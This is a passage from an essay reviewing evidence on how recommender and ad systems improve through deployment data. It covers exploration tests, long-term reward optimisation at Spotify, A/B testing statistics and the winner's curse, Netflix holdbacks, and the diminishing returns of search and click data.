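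To measure the benefit of exploration, Chen and colleagues divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. One model always showed its top choices and learned from the 90% and the first 5%. The other sampled its recommendations and learned from the 90% and the second 5%. Both had the same amount of data, but the second model's data included some exploration. Its users watched 0.07% more. The effect is small, but only about one-nineteenth of that model's training data came from exploration. They expected a larger gain after extending exploration to all users.

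Exploration hurt performance more in a test of ad bidding at Meta, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). Meta's existing controller, which places bids for advertisers, is a formula with a couple dozen adjustable settings. To gather data, Meta randomly varied the controller's bids, typically by about 5%, on part of its traffic for two weeks, which reduced performance on that traffic by about half a percent. Meta then applied reinforcement learning to the logs to find better settings. In two A/B tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad impressions, the new settings improved the platform's performance metric by 0.17% and 0.16%. The loss during exploration was about three times the gain in percentage terms, but it was temporary and affected only some of the traffic. Rawat attributes the small gain to the quality of the existing controller.

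Among these tests, the most direct sign of a system improving through its own use comes from Facebook's system for deciding which notifications to send. Its first version learned from the logs of the system it was replacing. According to Rawat, A/B tests at first found no difference between the two, but the new system then did better as daily retraining added more data from its own decisions.

### Rewards that arrive weeks later

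*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes a system at the audio service Spotify that judges recommendations over 60 days, compared with YouTube's 4 to 10 hours. Spotify's existing model recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. The new system multiplies this probability by one plus the predicted number of later days on which the user will return to the show. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview and would return on one later day if they did, and a 6% chance of trying a history series and would return on five. The interview scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the series scores 0.06 × 6 = 0.36, so the new system recommends the series.

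In the first A/B test, each user received one recommendation on the home screen. The old policy, the new policy and two variants of the new one all recommended the same show for 37% of users. Among the rest, the new policy led to fewer first listens, but over 60 days users spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show. The second test ran for nine weeks and changed the order of a whole row of podcasts. By the eighth week, users' total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group. Listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2% over the first six weeks.

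Both results are real. The 81% applies to one show, for users whose recommendation could have changed, while the 1.7% covers all of a person's podcast listening anywhere in the app, most of which had nothing to do with the row of recommendations.

Spotify obtained these gains by making strong assumptions about how a recommendation affects later behaviour. It considered only whether the user returns to the recommended show, and it assumed that someone who discovers a show through a recommendation will return as often as someone who found it by searching. The first test confirmed that the system's predictions of return visits were accurate. Without such assumptions, the system would have to detect the effect of one recommendation in a person's total listening over 60 days. Maystre and colleagues could not distinguish the old policy from the new one that way even with 2.56 million users, and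 they calculated that doing so would take more than 120,000 times as much data as their method. This difficulty, an example of the credit assignment problem, helps explain why most recommenders still optimize immediate responses.

Newer research tries to learn from whole sessions. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) keep the ratios for several steps, whereas YouTube kept only one. Their reward counts likes and how much of each track the user played. A reward's weight falls by 10% with each step into the future, so a like ten tracks later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. On a public music dataset, the method had a higher estimated session reward than models trained to predict the next track. The estimates depend partly on a model that simulates how users would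 respond, so a live test could turn out differently.

Matveev and colleagues also question whether some recent systems optimize long-term reward at all. OneRec and OxygenREC are deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning on their own current recommendations. The team thinks this training mainly aligns them with a ranking model that supplies the reward. If so, better training can only bring the recommenders closer to that model's rankings, including its errors.

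### How far the baseline explains the gains

Rawat describes two more cases, both from Alibaba. On its shopping site Taobao, a system gave extra exposure to new products with good long-term prospects. In a one-week A/B test in 2021, it raised the sales value of new products by 18.03% compared with a ranker that only predicted clicks. In Alibaba's search ads, using reinforcement learning to adjust advertisers' bids raised purchases per unit of spending by 35.04% for ten advertisers who used different keywords. When 1,000 advertisers competed with each other, the gain was only 6.29%, but a version that also rewarded each bidder for the group's results gained 13.01%.

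| System | Baseline | Design | Metric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, Slate | Editors' order | Two-week A/B test | Clicks per view | More than +25% |
| MSN, Panel | Editors' order | A/B test | Clicks per view | +5.3% |
| Complex | Editors' choices | Live comparison | Clicks per view | More than +30% |
| TrackRevenue | Bandit without context | Live comparison | Revenue | +18% |
| Yahoo | Bandit without context | Offline replay | Clicks per view | +12.5% |
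| Alibaba ads, 1,000 bidders | Keyword bidding | A/B test | Purchases per unit of spending | +6.29% or +13.01% |
| Taobao | Click-prediction ranker | One-week A/B test | Sales value of new products | +18.03% |
| Spotify, one recommendation | Tuned short-term model | A/B test, 60-day follow-up | Minutes on the recommended show, affected users | +81% |
| Spotify, row of podcasts | Tuned short-term model | Nine-week A/B test | All podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
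| YouTube, exploration data | Production model | A/B test | Viewing time | +0.07% |
| YouTube, standard correction | Production model | A/B test | Viewing time | Not significant |
| YouTube, top-K correction | Production model with standard correction | A/B test | Viewing time | +0.85% |
| Meta ad bidding | Tuned controller | Two one-week A/B tests | Platform performance | +0.17% and +0.16% |

The table seems to support a simple rule that gains are in the double digits over editors and simple algorithms, and about 1% or less over mature systems. Yahoo's comparisons show that the baseline matters, because only the baseline changed. But the rule has exceptions in both directions. MSN's Panel gained only 5.3% over editors, while Spotify gained 81% over a heavily tuned model.

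Much of the difference comes from what each company counted. The tests with weak baselines mostly measured clicks on the part of the page that changed. YouTube changed one candidate generator among many and measured overall viewing time. If that generator produced a tenth of viewing, a 0.85% overall increase would mean that the viewing it produced rose 8.5%. Spotify's two tests had nearly the same baseline, but the gain fell from 81% to 1.7% when the metric covered all podcasts. Taobao's 18% gain counts only new products, and some of those sales may have replaced sales of older ones.

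I would therefore say, more cautiously, that gains of around 1% are typical when the existing system is mature and the metric covers the whole service. Spotify's 1.7% is the highest such figure in the table, and it came from changing the goal of the recommendations. This suggests that a mature system with little left to gain on its current goal may still improve a good deal if given a better one.

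There are also reasons to distrust the published numbers. Companies choose which tests to publish, and a company that launches whichever versions test best will tend to overestimate their gains. The abstract of Microsoft's paper mentions improvements of 25 to 30% on content but leaves out the Panel's 5.3%. YouTube's paper is more reassuring because it includes a null result. Figures can also get larger when people repeat them. In Streaming Media's *How Microsoft's Custom Decision Service Improves Content and Ad Engagement for Brands*, a Microsoft speaker put the gains at 40% for Complex and 30% for TrackRevenue, well above the paper's figures, though the speaker's figures may come from a later period.

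A small live test can mislead even when a company reports it fully. Alibaba's gain fell from 35% to 6% when many advertisers used the same method, because their bids raised one another's costs. Recommended videos and products compete for limited attention in a similar way. Offline results can also be too optimistic. Meta's simulator predicted a gain of more than 0.5%, about three times what the live tests found. Yahoo's replay method has a better record, but it cannot show how the new policy would have changed visitors' habits.

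Most of these problems make gains look larger than they are, so they strengthen the case that improvements over mature systems are small. The usual reply is that a small percentage of a very large service is worth a lot. On a service with a billion hours of viewing a day, 0.85% is 8.5 million extra hours. For a company that earns $100 billion a year from ads, a 0.17% increase in revenue is $170 million, far more than the salaries of the team that produced it. That is why companies keep paying for such work. An individual user would barely notice the change, since someone who watches an hour a day would watch about 30 seconds more.

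## A/B testing platforms, where people do the learning

YouTube's recommender learned from its logs automatically, but engineers came up with the top-K correction and kept it because of the results of an A/B test. Large internet companies handle most product changes this way, with people proposing ideas and keeping or dropping them based on how users behave.

### From an idea to a launch

Once an engineer has built a change, the platform divides users at random into a control group, which keeps the old version, and a treatment group, which gets the new one. It usually computes each user's group from their ID and the name of the experiment, so a person sees the same version on every visit and the groups in one test are unrelated to those in another. Users can therefore take part in many tests at once. Microsoft has reported running over 250 tests on a typical day on its search engine, Bing,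 with almost every user in about 15 of them.

The company also has to agree on what counts as an improvement. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, call the measure it uses for this the overall evaluation criterion. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, report that Bing relied heavily on the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for when it evaluated changes to the search experience. Microsoft estimates this "success rate" from what people do after searching. Guardrail metrics are measures, such as loading time or crashes, that a change must not make worse.

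Finally, someone decides whether to launch. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper from Spotify, recommends specifying which combination of results leads to a launch, because the risk of a wrong decision depends on that rule. If a launch requires passing five independent guardrail checks, and a harmless change passes each one 80% of the time, only about a third of harmless changes will pass all five.

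Faulty engineering can bias a test even when users are assigned at random. If a website uses a redirect to send the treatment group to the new page, that page loads more slowly and may lose even if its design is better. To catch such faults, platforms check that the two groups have the expected sizes and run A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version and any difference beyond chance suggests a bug.

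### How many users a small effect takes

Kohavi and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

*n* = 16σ²/δ².

Here δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the metric across users. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose 5% of users click and a change raises this to 5.025%, a relative increase of 0.5%. Then σ² = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and δ = 0.00025, which gives *n* ≈ 12.2 million users per group, or over 24 million in total.

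The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a real effect to pass that mark in 80% of tests, which is what 80% power means, its true size must be 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², which Kohavi and colleagues round up. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of users needed, for the same reason that halving a bandit's average loss takes four times the data.

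Rarer outcomes require even more users. If 1% of users buy something, detecting a 0.5% relative increase in purchases takes about 63 million users per group. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of common design changes, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. The tests were still too small to reliably measure effects on purchase rates or revenue per user.

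This pushes companies towards proxies. Bing's engineers considered long-run engagement more important than the success rate, but they based most launches on short-run metrics because they could rarely detect a change in the long-run ones. In the tests that Azevedo and colleagues studied, the standard error averaged 0.029% for the success rate and 0.158% for one of the long-run metrics. Measuring that long-run metric as precisely as the success rate would take about 30 times as many users.

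Small tests can produce very misleading results. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published case in which a new landing page supposedly raised conversions by 337%, based on 3 conversions among 82 visitors to the old page and 12 among 75 visitors to the new one. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken about 42,000 visitors per page.

### Most ideas fail, and some of the winners are false

Kohavi and colleagues also collected published estimates of how many tested ideas really improve the chosen metric. The figures are rough because the companies may count successes differently. The last two columns show how many of the statistically significant wins would be false if all the failed ideas had no effect.

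| Company | Ideas that succeed | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Suppose a company with a 10% success rate tests 1,000 ideas. At 80% power, it detects 80 of the 100 good ones. The other 900 do nothing, but 5% will look significant by chance, and half of those will look like improvements. That adds 22.5 false wins, so 22% of the 102.5 wins are false. If the tests have only 20% power, the company finds 20 good ideas and still gets 22.5 false wins. The share of wins that are false depends on how many ideas were good to begin with, although people often assume it equals the 5% significance level.

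A low success rate can reflect how hard a mature product is to improve, rather than bad engineers. Twitter gave this explanation on its engineering blog for why most of its tests barely moved the metrics. The estimates fit it, since the success rate at the heavily optimized Bing is less than half of Microsoft's overall rate.

### A few ideas produce most of the gains

Azevedo and colleagues examined 1,466 Bing tests, which had about 19 million users and lasted 11 days on average. They estimated that the average idea slightly lowered the success rate, so launching everything would have made Bing worse. Most measured effects were within a few hundredths of a percent of zero, but the largest gain was 1.5%. Practitioners valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars. A later version of the paper, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, found that the best 2% of ideas, or about 30, produced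 74.8% of the historical gains.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that at Bing, effects ten times as large are only about 14 times as rare. Under a bell curve, effects ten times the typical size would almost never happen.

People are also poor at recognizing these ideas beforehand. In 2012 a Bing employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines. The change needed only a few days of work, but managers gave it a low priority and left it for months (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017, *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*). When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, or over $100 million a year in the United States, according to Briefly's *A Worthless Headline*.

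If the gains come mainly from rare large successes, it makes sense to test many ideas on fewer users each. At Bing, a test with one million users would have a standard error of about 0.13%. It would miss most small improvements, but a 1.5% gain would be more than ten standard errors from zero. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that such a test has 75% of the value of one with 20 million users. In the later version of their paper, testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would have raised the gains by 17%, provided the extra ideas were as good as the others. That may be realistic, because in some parts of Bing about 20% of ideas never reached a live test after failing an offline screening that seemed to predict live results poorly.

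Without such outliers, a small test may be useless. Suppose every idea has an effect between −0.1% and 0.1%, the average effect is slightly negative, and the test's standard error is 0.5%. Then almost no result would justify a launch, and the company should test fewer ideas on more users. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that Bing's long-run metrics lacked the very heavy tails of the short-run ones, so their argument for small tests does not extend to the metrics that engineers cared about most.

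Netflix may benefit from smaller tests even without heavy tails. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted bell curves to the effects of past Netflix changes and still concluded that the company should run many more tests. Netflix tests typically had several million users, and at that size adding users to a test helped little, while testing more ideas was still valuable.

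### Why the reported wins add up to too much

A team that adds up the measured gains of everything it launched will usually overestimate the total. Some of the gains are false, and even the real ones tend to be smaller than measured, because a change is more likely to pass the launch threshold when chance favours it. This is known as the winner's curse.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests 100 changes that each raise a metric by 0.1%. Each test has a standard error of 0.1%, and the company launches every change with a measured gain above 0.2%. About 16 changes pass, with an average measured gain of 0.25%, so the team reports a total gain of 4.0%. That is 2.5 times the true total of 1.6%, even though every launched change works.

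At Airbnb, Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a way to estimate this bias for the total effect of launched features. The underlying calculation is fairly simple. If a change has a true effect *a*, a standard error *s* and a launch threshold *b*, its expected contribution to the bias is

*s*φ((*b* − *a*)/*s*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. In the example this is 0.024% per test, or 2.4% over all 100, which is exactly the difference between 4.0% and 1.6%. The sum has to include the tests that failed, because each of them could have passed by luck. In practice nobody knows *a*, but substituting the measured effects gives a correction of about 2.2% on average. That reduces the reported 4.0% to 1.8%, which is close to the truth.

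Another approach is to shrink each estimate towards the average effect of similar changes. Suppose the true effects of past changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05%, and the test has a standard error of 0.1%. Bayes' rule then gives the measurement a weight of 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.1²), or one fifth, so a measured gain of 0.25% becomes an expected gain of 0.05%. This works only if the assumed distribution is right. If the true effects have heavy tails, marginal wins should shrink a lot and very large ones hardly at all. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper, notes that many companies allocate resources to teams by their estimated impact, so uncorrected totals can distort budgets as well as reports.

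Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good makes matters worse. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) applied several stopping rules to past experiments. Following a common rule of thumb would have led to 78 launches, 50 of which would have shown no significant effect if the tests had run to the end. Following a rule that predicted the final result from the data so far would have led to 26 launches, 8 of which would have shown no significant effect at the end.

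Gains can also overlap. Two changes that help users find the same button may each raise purchases by 1% when tested alone, but launching both may raise them by only 1.2%. Correcting for luck doesn't fix this, but withholding all the changes from a group of users lets a company measure the combined effect directly.

One remedy for false wins is a stricter threshold. According to Kohavi, Airbnb's search team required a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05 and repeated tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the change does nothing.) For 1,000 ideas with an 8% success rate and tests of the usual size, the stricter threshold reduces false wins from 23 to about 5, but it also reduces true wins from 64 to about 47. Under the repeat policy, many of the lost true wins would be tested again.

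Sudijono and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. If launching costs nothing, they argue, a company should launch any change with a positive expected effect, even if there's a good chance it won't help. For a typical Netflix test, this implies a p-value threshold closer to 0.5 than to the usual 0.05. In their simulations, using the usual threshold sometimes lost nearly 80% of the possible gains. The two positions can be reconciled, since a change can be worth launching even when the evidence is too weak to claim that it succeeded. The usual threshold would be about right for Netflix if launching a change cost as much as a year's work by several engineers, which Sudijono and colleagues call realistic for some ideas.

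Their finding that ideas are scarcer than users suggests that AI systems that can propose and build changes could make these platforms much more productive. But if many weak proposals lowered the success rate from 10% to 1%, 1,000 well-powered tests would yield 8 real wins and about 25 false ones.

### What bandits do faster and what they cannot do

A bandit can compare several versions much faster than A/B tests can. *Accelerated learning from recommender systems using multi-armed bandit* (Hejazinia, Eastman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the holiday rental site Vrbo combined the two methods. A bandit tested up to six recommenders at once for one to two weeks, moving traffic every day towards those that got more clicks. Vrbo then compared the winner with the existing recommender in an A/B test lasting about four weeks. Testing all six in separate A/B tests would have taken 24 weeks.

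Vrbo kept the A/B test because the bandit needed a metric that responded within days. Clicks respond that quickly, but they may not predict the longer-term results the company wants. The bandit could also cut off traffic to a good recommender after one bad day, so Vrbo guaranteed each recommender a minimum share.

A bandit also cannot detect that its reward is poorly chosen. By contrast, Bing records thousands of metrics for its tests, so people can notice when one improves for the wrong reason. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that Bing's executives had chosen its share of all search queries as a long-term goal, but this share rose when a ranking bug forced people to search again. People may still miss such problems, especially if their team's budget depends on the metric.

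Bandits are better at fine adjustments for individual visitors, whereas a standard A/B test uses millions of people's behaviour over a week or more to settle one decision for everyone. But an A/B test can evaluate anything people can build, including a new reward for the bandit, while the bandit can choose only among the options it has been given. Spotify's podcast recommender, for example, could have kept getting better at predicting first listens, but people had to change it to count return visits.

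## Long-term holdbacks and studies of what more data is worth

A holdback lets companies avoid the overcounting that comes from adding up the results of separate A/B tests. They keep a random group of users on an old version while everyone else receives each new launch, then compare the two groups.

### Two months of updates at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day holdback on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was on the first day, while the other group had the production system, which engineers continued to update. Netflix had also tested these routine updates individually. Engineers changed the design and training of the ranking models, the weight given to plays, viewing time and ratings, and the features the models use. They also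 added specialized models for particular parts of the app.

| Measure | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Distinct titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes or to the end | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |

With the updates, someone who watches Netflix on 240 days a year would watch on about one extra day every two years. People also tried more titles without spending much more time, so viewing time per title fell by about 0.8%. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, and so did the share that they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues point out that each additional title a person plays suits them less well, so extra plays can lower the average even if nobody's first choice got worse. The updates helped people find more to watch, but it is unclear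 whether the typical choice improved.

Because Netflix assigned subscribers at random, the updates as a bundle caused these differences. The test can't show which updates mattered, and it provides little evidence about the value of accumulating data. Engineers mostly found better ways to use the viewing records Netflix already had, so the test mainly measures engineering by experiment. All six authors worked for Netflix, which runs such holdbacks periodically, and these results come from one holdback.

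### What a decade of better algorithms was worth

No company would put millions of customers back on a ten-year-old system to measure its progress. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, simulated this instead, using 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers. Their model treats each day as a choice between roughly 7,000 titles and watching nothing. The probability that a user chooses title *j* is

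*P*(*j*) = exp(*v*ⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(*v*ₖ)),

where *v*ⱼ measures how well the title fits the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The sum runs over all titles, and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

Suppose the exponentials for all titles add up to 1, so the user watches something on half of all days, and a recommendation triples a title's exponential. Recommending a title that starts at 0.1 raises the sum to 1.2 and the chance of watching something to 54.5%. Recommending one that starts at 0.01 raises the chance to only 50.5%. A good algorithm therefore uses its limited space for titles the user is already inclined to watch.

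This also makes the effect of recommendations hard to measure, since people might have found those titles anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues used the random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations for exploration. They checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix showed some categories of titles more often and others less often. The predicted and measured shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86.

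They then replaced the recommendations with those of simpler algorithms. Random recommendations would reduce engagement, meaning the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Matrix factorization, Netflix's main approach about ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%. This method describes each user and each title by a short list of numbers inferred from past viewing and recommends the titles whose numbers best match the user's.

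These figures are less certain than the holdback's because nobody in the study used the older algorithms. The experiment tested fairly small changes in what Netflix recommended, so it can't confirm predictions about replacing the whole system. The team also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, and a tuned one would probably lose less than 4%. But they assumed in the simulation that people would trust poor recommendations as much as good ones, which makes the losses look too small. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

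### Has Netflix reached a plateau?

Aridor and colleagues compare a 0.21% gain in days with a play to the 4% gap between matrix factorization and the current system. The gain is about one-twentieth of that gap. If Netflix gained that much every two months, it would match the previous decade's progress in a little over three years.

Four percent over ten years is 0.4% a year, while 0.21% every 60 days is about 1.3% a year. Netflix may be improving three times as fast as before, but there are other possible explanations. One number comes from an experiment and the other from a simulation with a doubtful baseline. The two months may have been unusually good. Some updates may also replace earlier ones, in which case the gains from successive holdbacks could not be added together.

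A frozen recommender may also get worse as new titles arrive and tastes change, as MSN's frozen policies did. Part of the gap in a holdback would then come from the old version's decline, and adding up the gaps from several holdbacks would count that part as progress each time. If only a third of the 0.21% lasted, Netflix would be improving at about its average pace for the decade.

However, the average over 60 days may understate the gap on the last day, because the two groups started with the same system and updates arrived throughout the test. The weekly effects were stable or growing, so there is no sign that the gains were a passing novelty.

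Netflix had therefore not stopped improving in early 2025. Improvement may still be getting harder, since a company could keep gaining 0.2% every two months by hiring more engineers and buying more computing power each year. Finding out would require a series of holdbacks over several years and the cost of the work done in each period.

### More data about the same person

Netflix's updates changed the software, but other researchers have kept the software fixed, or nearly so, and studied what happens as the data grows. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment of this kind, which ran for more than 20 weeks on a large German news site. Editors arranged the homepage, but in a random half of sessions an algorithm replaced the fourth article with the one it predicted the reader was most likely to click, out of about 80 on the page. It based this prediction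 on the reader's own clicks and on what everyone else was reading at the time.

Across all sessions, the algorithm's choices drew 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors' choices. However, many sessions came from people the site knew almost nothing about. When Claussen and colleagues compared each reader's sessions with and without the algorithm, the algorithm drew about 4% more clicks.

The editors did better for readers with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm overtook them at around five visits, and by 50 it was drawing 18.5% more clicks. Its advantage barely grew after that, although the most frequent readers had made over 1,000 visits. This is probably because the algorithm was learning only which categories of news each person preferred. Fifty visits may be enough to learn that someone reads about football and tax policy, and further visits mostly confirm it. An algorithm that also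 learned which writers or arguments a reader liked might have gained more from the later visits.

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) examined how errors in Amazon's sales forecasts changed with the number of products, *N*, and the number of periods a product had been on sale, *T*. Theory suggested that errors would shrink in proportion to 1/√*N* + 1/√*T*. In practice, forecasts improved as a product's own sales history grew longer, but adding more products had essentially no effect. This was not an experiment, though, and products that stay on sale for a long time may be easier to predict for other reasons.

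### More users

Search engines seem to benefit more from other people's data than Amazon did from other products' data. In *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo's results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it. In *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), they added that Yahoo learned more efficiently from many users when it also had more data about each one. For example, a click on a page about jaguars is more informative if the search engine knows that the person usually reads about cars. Estimates that treat the number of users and the data per user as separate inputs can therefore understate a large company's advantage.

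Claussen and colleagues found a limit to this. The German site had between about 430,000 and 750,000 visitors a day. After busier days, the algorithm did better for new readers whose tastes were close to the average, but hardly any better for those with unusual tastes. The evidence is somewhat weak because the news is also different on busy days, but it makes sense that more users help most when their tastes resemble those of the person the system is trying to serve.

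The model that Zielnicki and colleagues built needed many users because it learned what each title was like from who watched it. When they trained it on only 1% of their two million users, its score for predicting how viewers switch between titles fell by nearly 60%. A version that started from descriptions and human-written tags did better until the viewing-based model had data from about 30% of users, or 600,000 people. After that, the viewing-based model was more accurate, though its gains were shrinking. Human knowledge can replace a lot of data at the start, but here it also limited how accurate the model became.

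### Rare searches

An average can hide large differences between common and rare requests. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and ran the same searches with different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

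For the most popular 5% of distinct searches, Cliqz's quality stopped improving at about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the other 95%, quality was lower and still rising even when Cliqz used all its data. People typed most of these searches only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of traffic. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare searches than for popular ones.

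Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets. But the way they reduced the data may have inflated the estimates. They multiplied the number of clicks on each result by the share of data they kept and rounded down. With half the data, ten clicks became five, but a single click became zero. If Cliqz had had half as many users, about half of those single clicks would have remained. Rare searches have many results with very few clicks, so the rounding may exaggerate how much the last half of the data helped.

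The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020, and a court ruled in 2024 that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. One proposed remedy was to make Google share search data with competitors. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal logs to estimate the effect of sharing data. They followed queries that were new to Bing and measured how the click-through rate rose as more people entered them. The rate grew with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data raised it by the same amount.

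By this estimate, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If Google had eight times as much data as Bing, which is three doublings, each doubling would add about 0.4 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a consultant for Google in litigation.

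The German and American results can be reconciled. On a logarithmic curve, the difference between two companies depends on the ratio of their data, and Cliqz was many doublings behind Google, while Bing was only a few behind. Klein and colleagues also mention an experiment on a small Chinese search engine that lost access to the market leader's data. Clicks on its search suggestions fell by a noticeable but moderate 4.6%.

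Better results may not win many users either. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, some Google users who had been offered $10 to switch to Bing saw its results in reverse order. They rated the results less relevant, but Bing's share of users fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. In simulations, giving Bing Google's data barely changed its market share, while removing users' inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality raised it from 11% to 24%. Much of Google's lead over Bing therefore seems to have little to do with learning from clicks.

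### Data that goes out of date

All these curves treat a click from last year as equal to one from yesterday. A programming error on the German news site showed that recent clicks can be worth much more. Someone had written the year 2017 into the code, so on 1 January 2018 the algorithm stopped receiving new data about individual readers. In the six days before the team noticed, the algorithm's choices drew 11% fewer clicks than the editors' choices, and the loss grew each day. It was smaller for readers with a long history. The size of the effect may be unusual, since this was a single holiday week and reading in late December may be a poor guide to January.

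Old data can be nearly worthless even when a steady supply of new data is valuable. Claussen and colleagues cite a study by Chiou and Tucker that found no measurable change in the accuracy of search results when Yahoo cut the time it kept users' search records from 13 months to 3, and Bing from 18 months to 6. Both companies still had months of recent searches, which apparently contained most of the useful information in the older ones.

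A company with a large archive therefore has less of a lead than the size of the archive suggests. A competitor with the same daily traffic could catch up fairly soon, though that much traffic is hard to get.

ByteDance's tests on public ad data showed that retraining more often also has diminishing returns. The right interval depends on how quickly the subject changes, so a film recommender can probably go longer between retrainings than a news recommender.

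Fresh data doesn't help with events that have no precedent. On days with surprising political news or unexpected German gold medals at the Winter Olympics, the news algorithm did worse relative to the editors than on ordinary days. Editors could judge a story's importance before anyone had clicked on it.

### Getting more from the same data

Where a curve flattens depends on the model as well as the data. Zielnicki and colleagues mention a 2019 critique which argued that newer recommendation algorithms offered little gain over traditional ones such as matrix factorization, and they present the 4% difference at Netflix as evidence against it. Their baseline was untuned, which weakens this evidence, but the holdback supports their view because better models and training produced gains within two months.

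Aridor and colleagues explain those gains with a simple model. When a recommender can't predict what a person would like best, it recommends a popular title. Suppose that of 100 viewers, 60 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular title and 10 an obscure one. The recommender already serves the first 60 well. If an update raises its success rate by ten percentage points in each of the other two groups, three more people get the right moderately popular title and one more gets the right obscure one. In practice the gain for obscure titles is likely to be even smaller, because so few people have watched them that even a better model has little data to learn from.

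The holdback results matched this pattern. Recommendations and viewing shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%. The sum of titles' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The updates had made Netflix's existing data on moderately popular titles more useful, but they barely changed the share of viewing that went to the least popular half of the catalogue.

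## Experiments on the gap between engagement and user value

Most of the gains that companies report from deployment learning are in engagement or revenue. They show that people clicked, watched or bought more, which is only indirect evidence that people were better off. At Netflix, for example, subscribers played more titles after the updates but gave a slightly smaller share of them a positive rating. Engagement and value usually overlap a good deal, but the difference becomes a problem when software searches a large catalogue for whatever scores highest on engagement.

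### Why the top of a ranking collects errors

Suppose a news site ranks articles by a score based on clicks, while readers care about how useful an article is. Each score equals the article's true value plus an error. The values average 50 and the errors average zero, and both follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Half of the variance in scores then comes from error, so an article that scores 90 has a true value of 70 on average, because half of its 40-point lead over the average article is error. Unusually good A/B test results tend to overstate the true effect for the same reason.

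In a pool of 1,000 articles, the top one scores about 96 and is worth about 73. In a pool of a million, it scores about 119 and is worth about 84. The larger pool helps readers, but anyone judging by the score alone would think it helped them about twice as much as it did.

Errors can do more harm when they don't follow a bell curve. Suppose ten of the 1,000 articles are worth only 40 points each but have misleading headlines that add 60 points to their scores. The top-scoring article is then almost certainly one of those ten, and readers would be better off with an article picked at random. More click data won't help, because people really do click on those articles.

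### When people choose what they don't want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can serve its users badly even if its only goal is their welfare. In the paper's model, each user has a considered preference, which takes into account other ways to spend the time, and an impulse, which responds only to the latest item. When an item triggers the impulse, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

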